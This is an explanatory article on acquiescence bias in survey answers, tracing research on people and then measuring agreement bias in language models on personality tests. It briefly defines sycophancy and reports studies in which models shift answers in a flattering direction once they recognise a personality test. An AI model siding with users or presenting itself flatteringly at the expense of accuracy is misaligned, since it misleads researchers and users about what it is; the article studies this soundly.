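# Acquiescence and agreement bias in language model survey answers

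## What is acquiescence, and how was it found in people?

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied it in people since the 1940s, because so many questionnaires consist of statements to agree or disagree with. If a person tends to agree, their score partly measures that tendency. More recently, researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers report the scores as a model's personality, politics or values, but acquiescence can distort these scores too.

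Someone who agrees with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" on a personality questionnaire may be talkative at home and quiet at work. But if they agree with both statements in pair after pair of opposites, their answers reflect a habit of agreeing more than how talkative they are. This habit is called acquiescence, or yea-saying. The opposite habit, disagreeing regardless of content, is called nay-saying. Directional response bias is a broader term for any tendency to favour one end of a scale, or one particular option, regardless of content.

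Psychologists call each statement an item. Respondents usually answer on a rating scale, for instance from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". According to *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, a study of a questionnaire for Brazilian school students, some young people are yea-sayers who use 4 and 5 far more often than 1 and 2 whatever the item is about, and others do the reverse. On a scale measuring extraversion, "I am talkative" is a forward-keyed item because agreement raises the score, and "I am quiet" is a reverse-keyed item because agreement lowers it. The researcher flips the answer to a reverse-keyed item before adding it to the total, so a 5 counts as a 1. A balanced scale has equal numbers of both kinds of item, so the effects of agreeing with every item cancel out.

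Acquiescence is easy to confuse with two other tendencies. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that makes the respondent look good, and it does depend on content. Already in 1960 Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, listed it as a separate line of research. Position bias is a preference for an option because of where it stands in the list. A pair of items with an obvious good and bad side separates all of these, provided that the researcher also prints the options in both orders:

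| Tendency | "I am kind" | "I am cruel" | Same items, with "disagree" printed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | agree | agree | agree, agree |
| Social desirability bias | agree | disagree | agree, disagree |
| Position bias (first option) | agree | agree | disagree, disagree |

If a questionnaire always prints "agree" in the same place, acquiescence can't be distinguished from a preference for that position. When the options have letters, a further complication is label bias, a preference for an option because of its letter or word. People show position effects too. Krosnick (1999) reports in *Survey Research*, a review of the field, that every order effect on record favours early options when people read the list, and nearly all favour late options when the list is read aloud.

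### The evidence from surveys

According to the textbook chapter *Acquiescence Bias*, the psychologist Lee Cronbach gave people a true-or-false test in 1942 and noticed that some of them chose "true" more often than others did. In 1946 he used the term "response set" for any habit that leads people to answer differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. In 1960 Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston wrote of yeasayers and naysayers, and treated the tendency to agree as a personality variable.

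Survey researchers studied acquiescence with the split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of the sample get different wordings of a question. *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) summarises a well-known one on crime by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. One half was asked whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and the other half was asked about the reverse statement. Anyone who agrees with the first statement ought to disagree with the second, so the two percentages should match. But 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second, a gap of 16.4 points. If the tendency to agree is equally strong in both halves, the gap is twice the size of that tendency, because it raises agreement with the first statement and lowers disagreement with the second.

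In 1974, the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asked half its sample to agree or disagree with a statement about women in politics and gave the other half a balanced choice between two views. The wording affected the answers, and *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that this effect generally appeared again in 1982.

The usual figure for the size of acquiescence in people is about 10%. It comes from Krosnick's review, and rests on several ways of looking for the same thing:

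- Across 10 studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion and 42% disagreed with its opposite.
- Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both.
- Across eight studies, 14% more people agreed with an assertion than chose the same view when the question offered two views side by side.
- Across more than 40 studies, answers to mutually exclusive statements correlated at only −.22, where one would expect a strongly negative number.

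These findings are not equally strong evidence of acquiescence. Carelessness would move the correlation between opposite statements towards zero even if people had no preference for "agree", and so would pairs that are not quite opposites. The comparison with two-sided questions also has a weakness, because, as Kalton and Schuman point out, spelling out an alternative can bring in new issues and so change the choice. It is harder to explain away the finding that more people agree with both statements than reject both, since random marking should produce about as many of each. Krosnick also describes an experiment in which people guessed what answers an experimenter was imagining, without hearing any question. They guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree".

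The 10% is a gap between two forms of a question, not the share of people who agree with everything. It also varies, as a recent dispute shows. In 2023 Seth Hill and Molly Roberts published survey experiments on political rumours in which each respondent saw, at random, either a claim ("Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump") or its negation. They concluded that acquiescence can inflate the apparent share of believers in some conspiracy theories by 50% or more. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the main effect, but found that 14 respondents had an education value of −3105, the vendor's code for "none of the above". Without those 14, the people most prone to agree were those with postgraduate degrees, the opposite of what decades of research had found.

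Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 on two panels. On the original online platform (2,193 respondents), the gap between wordings was about 12 points, close to the original 15, and the unexpected link with education reappeared. On a better panel (3,036 respondents), where the company could check what people said about their schooling, the gap was about 5 points and the link with education disappeared. They attribute the original platform's results to inattentive and fraudulent respondents who claim a doctorate and click "true". Attention checks did not remove all of these respondents. Any claim that a language model acquiesces more or less than people therefore needs to specify which people.

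### Why people agree

Psychologists have mostly attributed acquiescence to personality, on the view that some people are agreeable in everything they do, including answering questionnaires. Sociologists have instead looked at the relationship between respondent and researcher. A respondent who sees the researcher as having higher status may agree with the statements out of courtesy, as if the researcher had personally asserted them.

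Krosnick's own explanation is that many respondents avoid the effort of answering carefully, which involves interpreting the question, searching memory, weighing what comes up and choosing an option. They settle for an answer that is good enough, which he calls satisficing, after a term of the economist Herbert Simon. In weak satisficing, the respondent thinks about the statement but starts, as most people do, by looking for reasons to agree, and tires before getting to the reasons against. In strong satisficing, the respondent agrees without evaluating the statement, because agreeing is polite. The theory predicts more acquiescence when the question is hard, when the respondent is less able or practised, and when motivation is low.

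A related explanation is that people automatically accept a statement as they take it in, and that rejecting it takes effort because they have to reconsider it in a separate step. On this view, a respondent who skips that step will accept both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* credits this idea to Knowles and Condon, who built on the work of the psychologist Daniel Gilbert.

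The evidence doesn't single out one of these causes, and several are probably at work at once. Survey researchers have reported since 1960 that less educated people acquiesce more, which fits both deference and low effort. Krosnick gives a correlation in people's acquiescence of about .75 over one month, .67 over four months and .35 over four years, a larger decline than we would expect if personality were the only cause. People are also more likely to acquiesce to the same degree on two items when the items are closer together in a questionnaire, which looks more like a passing mood than a trait.

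### Rorer's objection

In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer argued in "The Great Response-Style Myth" that styles such as acquiescence explain very little of how people answer personality inventories. If acquiescence is a habit of the person, somebody who agrees with statements on one questionnaire regardless of what they say should do the same on the next. But a 1962 study, "Acquiescence and Social Desirability Response Sets, Item Characteristics, and Conformity", had found that such answers generalized little across different kinds of content or item format.

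One reply is that personality inventories are the wrong place to look for acquiescence. In *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, a review of the evidence published a year after Rorer's paper, Messick (1966) recalls that psychologists first thought of acquiescence as a readiness to agree with items that leave a person at a loss for an answer. Most people know whether they are talkative, but they may have no idea what to think about an unfamiliar law in an opinion survey. This fits what Kalton and Schuman reported in 1982. The dominant view was that acquiescence mattered little in psychological testing, but there was evidence from as early as 1960 that surveys were different. In that research, less educated people seemed more authoritarian partly because they agreed more.

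The correlations in Krosnick's review partly support Rorer, because they show only a modest general disposition to acquiesce. People's acquiescence on one set of agree/disagree items correlates at .34, on average, with their acquiescence on a set about something else, so one set predicts about 12% (.34 squared) of the variation in the other. For yes/no questions, the average correlation is .16.

Rorer's case is about differences between people, such as whether Smith reliably agrees more than Jones. It doesn't address the average. A whole sample can lean ten points towards "agree" even if nobody in it has a lasting habit of agreeing. With language models, researchers usually need to establish that average lean first, because a study may involve only a few models and each one's answers get treated as its views.

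### Putting a questionnaire to a language model

There is some reason to expect models to acquiesce, because they learn from text that people wrote (Braun, 2025, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*). But models don't get bored during a survey, so explanations of human acquiescence that rely on fatigue have no clear counterpart. The result also depends on several choices the researcher makes about how to ask the questions.

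Researchers can give a model the survey items separately or together. A model's only record of earlier questions is its context, the text it receives with a request. Braun sent every question as an independent request, so the model answered each one with no record of the others. If the whole questionnaire runs in one conversation, the earlier answers become part of the context. The model may then avoid contradicting itself by disagreeing with "I am quiet" because it agreed with "I am talkative", which would hide acquiescence. It may also continue a run of 4s, which would exaggerate acquiescence. Neither format is the correct one, but results from the two are not directly comparable.

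Researchers must also decide what counts as the model's answer. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The researcher can let the model write a reply and record it, as Braun did with instructions to answer in one word. Of 38,010 replies to questions with two named options, 92.4% consisted of the option alone, and nearly all the rest began with the option and went on to explain it. But a single reply doesn't show how close the decision was. At the common setting Braun used (a "temperature" of 1.0), the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a model that gives the two options probabilities of 55% and 45% can easily return the same word as one that gives them 99% and 1%.

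A researcher can also measure agreement from the probabilities of the answer tokens, without having the model write an answer. If $p_A$ is the probability of "agree" as the next token and $p_D$ that of "disagree", the strength of agreement is taken to be $p_A/(p_A+p_D)$. If the values are 0.30 and 0.10, for example, the score is 0.75. This method detects even a slight lean, but the formula ignores the remaining 60% of the probability, which was on other tokens, perhaps the opening of a sentence such as "As an AI". The score can therefore describe a choice that the model would seldom have made in writing.

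The kind of model tested also matters. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it answers a questionnaire by continuing the document with whatever would plausibly come next, and its answer doesn't represent any particular respondent. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions or match human preferences, and it replies as an assistant. Braun's study tested only instruction-tuned models. This further training may also contribute to sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with or please its user at the expense of accuracy or of its own earlier answer. Sycophancy requires a user to please, whereas a questionnaire item is a statement that nobody in the conversation has claimed to believe.

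Finally, the researcher may add a persona, a short description such as "You are a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio". Answers given without a persona represent the model's default behaviour, and any acquiescence in them is an error to remove. Adding a persona makes the answers represent a person instead. A team that wants to replace a survey of 1,000 people might write 1,000 personas and compare the spread of answers with the real survey. A model that never acquiesced would imitate those people poorly, so it should acquiesce about as much as they do, whether that means the 5 points of one panel or the 12 of another.

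## How does agreeing with everything change a score, and what cancels it?

Whether researchers want to remove a model's acquiescence or compare it with people's, they first have to separate it from the trait they set out to measure. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, do this with an equation that treats every answer as a sum of parts:

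$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the answer and $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's true position on the trait is $\theta$. The keying $k$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, so a high $\theta$ raises answers to the first kind and lowers answers to the second. The bias $b$ moves answers to both kinds in the same direction. If higher numbers mean agreement, a positive $b$ is acquiescence and a negative $b$ is nay-saying. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise that varies from item to item and mostly averages out over a long questionnaire.

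Suppose a respondent is in the middle on extraversion ($\theta = 3$) but has a bias of 0.8. Their average answer is 3.8 both for items like "I am talkative" and for items like "I am quiet". Reverse scoring subtracts the answers to the reverse-keyed items from 6, so the average for those items becomes 2.2. The respondent then looks extraverted on the forward-keyed items and introverted on the reverse-keyed ones.

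In general, and leaving out the noise, the scored answer is $\theta + b$ on a forward-keyed item. On a reverse-keyed item the raw answer is $2m - \theta + b$, and subtracting it from $2m$ gives $\theta - b$. If $p$ is the share of reverse-keyed items, the average score is

$$(1-p)(\theta + b) + p(\theta - b) = \theta + b(1 - 2p)$$

For the respondent above, this gives:

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Score for extraversion (true value 3) |
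|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.32 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 |

Only the balanced scale gives the true value. On any other scale, the score depends partly on which items the researcher picked. If a questionnaire measures several traits and the share of reverse-keyed items differs between them, this respondent will score high on some traits and low on others, even if they are in the middle on every trait.

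### Separating the trait from the bias

With both kinds of item, a researcher can estimate the trait and the bias separately. Let $R_f$ be the average raw answer to the forward-keyed items and $R_r$ the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any flipping. According to the model, $R_f = \theta + b$ and $R_r = 2m - \theta + b$. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

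$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f - R_r) \qquad\qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_f + R_r) - m$$

The hats mark estimates. If a respondent averages 4.5 on the forward-keyed items and 2.5 on the reverse-keyed ones, half the difference is 1, and adding the midpoint of 3 gives a trait estimate of 4. Half the sum is 3.5, and subtracting the midpoint gives a bias estimate of 0.5. The scale needs both kinds of item, but not in equal numbers, because the researcher averages each kind separately before combining them.

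Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measure the same thing with an index they call agree bias. After flipping the reverse-keyed answers, they subtract the average score on the reverse-keyed items from the average on the forward-keyed items. The forward-keyed average is $\theta + b$ and the reverse-keyed average is $\theta - b$, so agree bias is $2b$. Their example is a bot that always gives the highest rating. It scores 5 on the forward-keyed items and 1 on the reverse-keyed items, so its agree bias is 4 and its $b$ is 2, the largest possible values on a five-point scale.

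It is easy to get this index wrong by forgetting to flip the answers. The difference between the raw averages is $2(\theta - m)$, which measures the trait and contains no bias. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, corrects an earlier version that used this raw difference as its index of acquiescence. The corrected version converts the scale to run from 0 to 1, averages $R_f$ and $R_r$, and subtracts 0.5, which gives $b/4$ on a five-point scale. After this change and a repair to the scoring of reverse-keyed items, the acquiescence shift for GPT-5.4 mini went from +1.29 to +0.21 standard deviations.

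Meyer and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation between respondents comes from bias. Suppose that trait and bias vary independently from one respondent to the next, with variances $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. Respondents with a higher trait have a higher $R_f$ and a lower $R_r$, while respondents with a higher bias have more of both. The covariance of the two averages, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is therefore $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. With enough items for the noise to average out, each average has a variance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$. Dividing gives the correlation $\rho$ (rho), and rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

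$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} \qquad\qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

A correlation of −0.8 means bias accounts for 10% of the variation, and +0.7 means it accounts for 85%. With few items, noise moves the correlation towards zero and the share towards 50%.

This share describes differences between respondents, so it can miss a lean they all have in common. If every model had a bias of exactly 0.8, bias would explain none of the variation between models, yet every score on a forward-keyed scale would be 0.8 too high. To find a common lean, a researcher has to look at the average of $\hat b$.

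### Why biased answers look reliable

Psychologists usually justify adding up the items of a scale by showing that the answers vary together. They often summarise this internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha. For $n$ items whose scored answers have an average correlation of $\bar r$ between pairs,

$$\alpha = \frac{n\bar r}{1 + (n-1)\bar r}$$

Researchers usually read reliability values such as 0.85 or 0.95 as evidence that the items measure one coherent trait. But a shared bias also makes answers vary together. For example, respondents to a 10-item scale might differ a little in the trait (a variance of 0.1) and a lot in bias (0.9). With a noise variance of 0.5, each item then has a total variance of 1.5.

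If all 10 items are forward-keyed, any two of them share both the trait and the bias. Their covariance is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, and their correlation is 1.0/1.5, or about 0.67. The formula then gives an alpha of about 0.95, which would look excellent in a published paper, even though the trait accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the total score.

If the scale is balanced, pairs of items with the same keying still correlate at 0.67. In a pair with opposite keying, the bias raises one scored answer and lowers the other, so the covariance is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the correlation is about −0.53. Ten items make 45 pairs, 20 with the same keying and 25 with opposite keying, so the average correlation and alpha are both exactly zero.

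Alpha can even be negative, which confuses people who think of it as a proportion. A balanced scale has more pairs of items keyed in opposite directions than pairs keyed in the same direction, because no item can pair with itself. When bias is strong enough, the negative correlations in the opposite pairs outweigh the positive ones in the same-direction pairs. In this model, that happens once the bias variance is more than $n - 1$ times the trait variance, or nine times for a 10-item scale. In the example the ratio is exactly nine, so alpha is zero. Halving the trait variance to 0.05 gives an alpha of −0.5, close to the −0.52 that Meyer and colleagues found for models on one behavioural task.

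The total score on a balanced scale can still measure the trait when alpha is zero. In the balanced example, the bias cancels out of each respondent's average score, which leaves a variance of 0.1 from the trait and 0.05 from the noise (0.5 divided by 10 items), so two thirds of the variation comes from the trait. Alpha doesn't reflect this because it depends on how single items correlate, and the bias is still in every item. A collapse in alpha on balanced scales is therefore good evidence that bias produced the high values elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that the models have no traits.

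Something similar happens with people. Fong, Ho and Lam (2010), in *Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses*, analysed a health survey of more than 30,000 adolescents in Hong Kong. Alpha was 0.87 for two items on emotional problems worded in the same direction, but only 0.33 for two items on mental health worded in opposite directions. The pairs also differ in content, which may explain part of the gap. But Fong and colleagues estimated that 4% to 8% of students gave the same answer regardless of the item, and that 1.5% to 11% answered at random. They estimated that without these students the 0.33 might have been as high as 0.66. They also found that random answers can raise alpha. If most sincere answers are near the top of the scale, students who answer at random score low on every item, which makes the items appear related.

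People can answer survey items consistently without understanding them. Mindset questionnaires ask people whether they think intelligence can change. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes an experiment that replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai" for some respondents. Their answers fell into two tight groups, one for the items that said gavagai can change and one for the items that said it can't. Answers to the items about intelligence formed a single group.

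### Why social desirability survives balancing

A respondent who wants to look good answers "I am kind" and "I am cruel" as a kinder person would. In the model, social desirability bias therefore amounts to adding a quantity $d$ to the trait:

$$x = m + k(\theta + d - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

After reverse scoring, both kinds of item contain $\theta + d$. The average over a balanced scale and the trait estimate from half the difference both equal $\theta + d$. If $d$ is 0.8, a respondent at the midpoint for kindness scores 3.8 however many items the researcher reverses. For neuroticism, where a low score looks better, $d$ is negative.

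Meyer and colleagues rely on this to argue that social desirability can't explain the biases they found. If models favored socially desirable answers, the distortion would appear in the trait estimates and not in $\hat b$. The argument is sound for scales where one end is clearly more desirable. It also means that a trait estimate free of acquiescence may still be far from the true value.

### Designs that cancel the bias

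Balanced keys leave the answer format unchanged and let researchers measure the bias. Scores from such a scale need no further correction if the model holds, but researchers who analyse single items still have to account for the bias. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* found that adding a term for acquiescence made the analysis fit answers to a balanced personality questionnaire much better. A common way to add this term is the random intercept model, which *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* applies to a German questionnaire. The model gives each respondent a quantity, the same as $b$, that affects all items equally and is unrelated to the trait. This method makes sense only if the scale has reverse-keyed items, because otherwise the trait can't be distinguished from the bias. A better fit also doesn't guarantee better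 scores. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* reports that modelling the bias this way did not bring people's scores closer to their true values.

Researchers can also stop asking for agreement. They can ask "How good or bad is your health?", with "good" and "bad" as answers, instead of "Do you agree or disagree that your health is good?" Survey researchers call these item-specific options. Since no option means "yes", a respondent can't say yes to everything. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, cites several studies in which item-specific options produced better measurements than agree/disagree options. However, they don't remove a preference for the last option or the highest number. If "good" always comes last, a model that prefers the last option will report good health, so the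 researcher would still need to vary the order or average over both orders.

With forced choice, the respondent compares two statements about different traits and picks the one that describes them better. A habit of agreeing adds the same amount, $b$, to the appeal of both statements, so it cancels in the comparison: $(\theta_1 + b) - (\theta_2 + b) = \theta_1 - \theta_2$. Social desirability cancels too, but only if the two statements are equally flattering. If the choice is between "Respect others" and "Shirk my duties", a respondent who wants to look good will pick the first.

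Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a questionnaire of matched pairs and tested it on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two models first rated the desirability of 100 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. (The same models' ratings of 100 adjectives correlated at .95 with people's ratings.) An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements whose ratings differed by at most 0.18. One pair is "Accept people as they are" and "Enjoy hearing new ideas", both rated 8.75. Another pairs two undesirable statements, "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) and "Dislike myself" (1.02).

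Each model answered as 50 invented people whose personalities the researchers had specified. It rated the 60 statements one at a time and also compared them in matched pairs, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. The instruction to impress shifted scores significantly in the flattering direction in all 45 combinations of nine models and five traits when the models rated single statements, but in only 4 of the 45 when they compared matched pairs.

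Scores from the pairs generally matched the specified personalities less well, although most correlations stayed above .50. Part of that difference may come from having half as many answers, since 60 statements make only 30 pairs. The experiment also tested how well models can fake a good impression on request, not how much they distort their answers unprompted. It didn't measure acquiescence, so the claim that forced choice cancels it rests on the algebra, which assumes that $b$ is equal for both statements.

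A bias toward one side could also affect the scores. The models answered on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is), so a model that tends to pick high numbers would favour the right-hand statement. In Okada and colleagues' published list of pairs, every agreeableness statement is on the left and every openness statement is on the right. If the models were given the pairs in that layout, a bias toward high numbers would raise openness on eight pairs and lower it on four. Putting each trait equally often on either side, with the same mix of keys on each, would prevent this.

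Forced choice also makes scoring harder. If the researcher gives a point for each chosen statement, every respondent's trait scores add up to the same total, so one trait can score high only if another scores low. Such scores, which psychologists call ipsative, can show that someone is more open than agreeable but not whether they are more open than someone else. Okada and colleagues avoid this problem with a statistical model that assigns each statement a hidden level of appeal, which depends on the respondent's traits. The model treats each answer as the difference between the two statements' levels.

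Psychologists disagree about how much forced choice reduces bias in people's answers. Bäckström and Björklund (2023), in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, used people's ratings of single statements to simulate the choices they would have made among sets of three. With many sets and a mixture of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the choices contained the same information about personality as the ratings, including the social desirability. They recommend wording the statements neutrally instead, so that neither end of a trait sounds better. But since they calculated the choices from the ratings, any desirability in the ratings was bound to carry over. The simulation can't show whether people answer differently when they actually choose between equally flattering statements.

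In *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) analyzed answers from 558 Spanish psychology students, who responded to 60 statements both as single ratings and as 30 forced-choice pairs. Ratings with no correction for acquiescence or social desirability gave the least valid scores overall. However, the correction's social desirability term seemed to absorb part of agreeableness, which is itself a desirable trait. The forced-choice scores were considerably less reliable, and Kreitchmann and colleagues concluded that the format would need more pairs.

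Meyer and colleagues propose an easier design, which they have not tested. It keeps the statements as they are and reverses the answer labels on half the items, so that 5 means "strongly agree" on some and "strongly disagree" on others. A preference for high numbers would then raise half the scores and lower the other half. They did try reversing the labels on every item, which made little difference, as one would expect, because the bias still affects all items alike. Reversing half would cancel the effect of a preference for a number or a position, but not of a preference for the word "agree", since a model with that preference would choose that word wherever it appeared.

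The designs therefore cancel different things:

| Design | Preference for agreeing | Preference for one end of the printed scale | Social desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced keys | cancels | cancels | remains |
| Item-specific options | no "agree" option to prefer | remains unless the order varies | remains |
| Forced choice | cancels | remains unless traits switch sides | cancels only if the pairs match |
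| Labels reversed on half the items | remains | cancels | remains |

### Where balanced keys fall short

Everything so far assumes that $b$ is the same for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls this improbable, partly because reverse-keyed items often contain a negation ("I am not talkative") and acquiescence may affect those differently. If the bias is 0.8 on forward-keyed items and 0.4 on reverse-keyed ones, a balanced scale still gives a score that is 0.2 too high. This is a particular worry with language models, which handle negation unreliably. To check for it, Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, and their results hardly changed.

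The two kinds of item may also measure different things, since someone who isn't sad isn't necessarily cheerful. *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* describes a draft 40-item questionnaire about bad habits of thinking, in which the answers split almost perfectly by keying. The forward-keyed items correlated at .64 with belief in conspiracy theories, and the reverse-keyed items at only .22. These correlations alone don't show whether the reverse-keyed items measure something else or acquiescence caused the gap. If people also had to agree with statements to score high on the conspiracy measure, acquiescence would raise the first correlation and lower the second.

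$\hat b$ can also be too large because the items themselves are easy to agree with. Suppose that "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" are both easy to agree with, and an unbiased respondent averages 3.4 on items like the first and 3.2 on items like the second. The formula gives a bias of 0.3, though the respondent has none. The error is the same for everybody who answers the same items, so it matters less when researchers compare models with each other or with people than when they report a single model's bias as a number.

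van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, go further and advise against reversing items at all. They studied 700 patients with inflammatory bowel disease who had completed a balanced questionnaire on fatigue. If reversal worked as intended, they reasoned, two items with nearly the same content and opposite wording ("I think I do a lot in a day" and "I think I do very little in a day") should correlate more strongly than two items with the same direction and slightly different content. That was not consistently so, and they blame inattention and confusion. They also point out that reversal can't stop anyone from acquiescing. A patient who agrees with everything will agree that they are tired and that they are fit, and the researcher learns nothing about their fatigue.

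This objection is right about the individual patient, but balanced keys are useful even if they don't change how anyone answers. They reveal a habit of agreeing and keep it from looking like fatigue. If 10 items had all been keyed in the same direction, that patient would have looked exhausted. Inattention may also lead a person to skim past a change of wording after a run of similar items, but this can't happen to a model that gets each item in a separate request.

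The objection is strongest for extreme cases, because the model adds the full bias even when that would push an answer past the end of the scale. On a five-point scale, if a respondent has a trait of 4.5 and a bias of 0.8, their forward-keyed answers stop at 5 instead of reaching 5.3, while their reverse-keyed answers average 2.3. The trait estimate is then 4.35 instead of 4.5, and the bias estimate is 0.65 instead of 0.8. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* argues similarly that acquiescence in people can't affect all items equally when the answers to some of them cluster near one end of the scale.

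As the bias grows, the balanced score moves towards the midpoint, and a respondent who gives the same number every time scores exactly 3 whatever their trait. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested answered the personality questionnaire this way. They look perfectly moderate on a balanced scale, and the repetition is visible only in the raw answers or, if the repeated number isn't 3, in $\hat b$.

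## Do models agree with opposite statements on personality tests?

Given two opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", many models agree with both and others disagree with both. The first tests found only a bias towards agreement. In 2023 Sühr and colleagues gave three models a 50-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The 1,015,342 people who had filled in the same questionnaire online had an average agree bias close to zero, while GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had about 1.5. Agree bias is twice $b$, so GPT-4 leaned towards agreement by about 0.3 points per answer on a five-point scale, and the other two by about 0.75.

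These values are high but not unheard of for a person. Fewer than one person in 200 had an agree bias as high as that of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. GPT-4's was higher than that of 89% of people, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When a model gave no usable answer, Sühr and colleagues recorded a 3, the midpoint. That pulls agree bias towards zero, so the models' real agree bias may have been somewhat stronger.

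Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, also distorted these early tests. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes. With one question at a time, GPT-4 scored mostly near the middle of the scale, for example 3.00 for extraversion and 2.87 for neuroticism. With 20 questions at a time, its extraversion score rose to 3.74 and its neuroticism score fell to 2.02. Across the five traits, scores moved in the flattering direction by about 1.2 standard deviations of the human population, a very large effect.

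Salecha and colleagues think that the models recognise a personality test once they see enough of it, and then answer as a likeable person would. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell that five random items came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test, even when it got only one question, had about the same effect as asking five questions together.

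To check whether acquiescence could explain the shift in scores, the researchers wrote two versions of the questionnaire. GPT-4's scores shifted by an average of 0.76 points when every item was forward-keyed and 0.37 when every item was reverse-keyed. Social desirability should shift scores equally in both versions, while acquiescence should add to the shift in one and subtract from it in the other. If nothing else differed, the average of the two shifts, about 0.57 points, would be the part due to social desirability.

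But the reversed items also differed in containing negations. A model that overlooks some of the "nots" will give unflattering answers by mistake, which also makes the shift smaller. The experiment also measured only the change between short and long batches, so a model that acquiesced equally in both would appear not to acquiesce at all. The experiment is good evidence of social desirability bias, but it doesn't show that acquiescence is small.

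In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Salecha said that reverse coding was the only remedy that had worked, though not very well. Reversing items doesn't remove social desirability bias, so any improvement must have another explanation, such as acquiescence or misread negations.

### The study of 56 models

Meyer and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, treating each of 56 instruction-tuned models as one respondent. Forty-six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. The other 10 were proprietary: three Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two of Alibaba's Qwen models, one Gemini model from Google and xAI's Grok 4.2. Each model answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, with every item in a fresh conversation and the temperature set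 to zero, so it always gave its most probable answer. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

For each trait, Meyer and colleagues calculated $\rho$, the correlation between respondents' average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. It is negative when answers mostly reflect the trait and positive when they mostly reflect bias. The correlation is strongly negative among people but strongly positive among models. Models that agree more with items like "I worry about things" also agree more with items like "I keep my cool".

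| Trait | People | All 56 models | Without the five constant responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

Converted into shares of variance, bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models, and only 9–16% of the differences between people.

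The last column leaves out the five models that gave the same number for every item. Four of them have 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the fifth, TildeOpen, has 30 billion. Without them, the correlations are lower and the bias share falls, but only to roughly 78–87%, so these five models don't explain the result.

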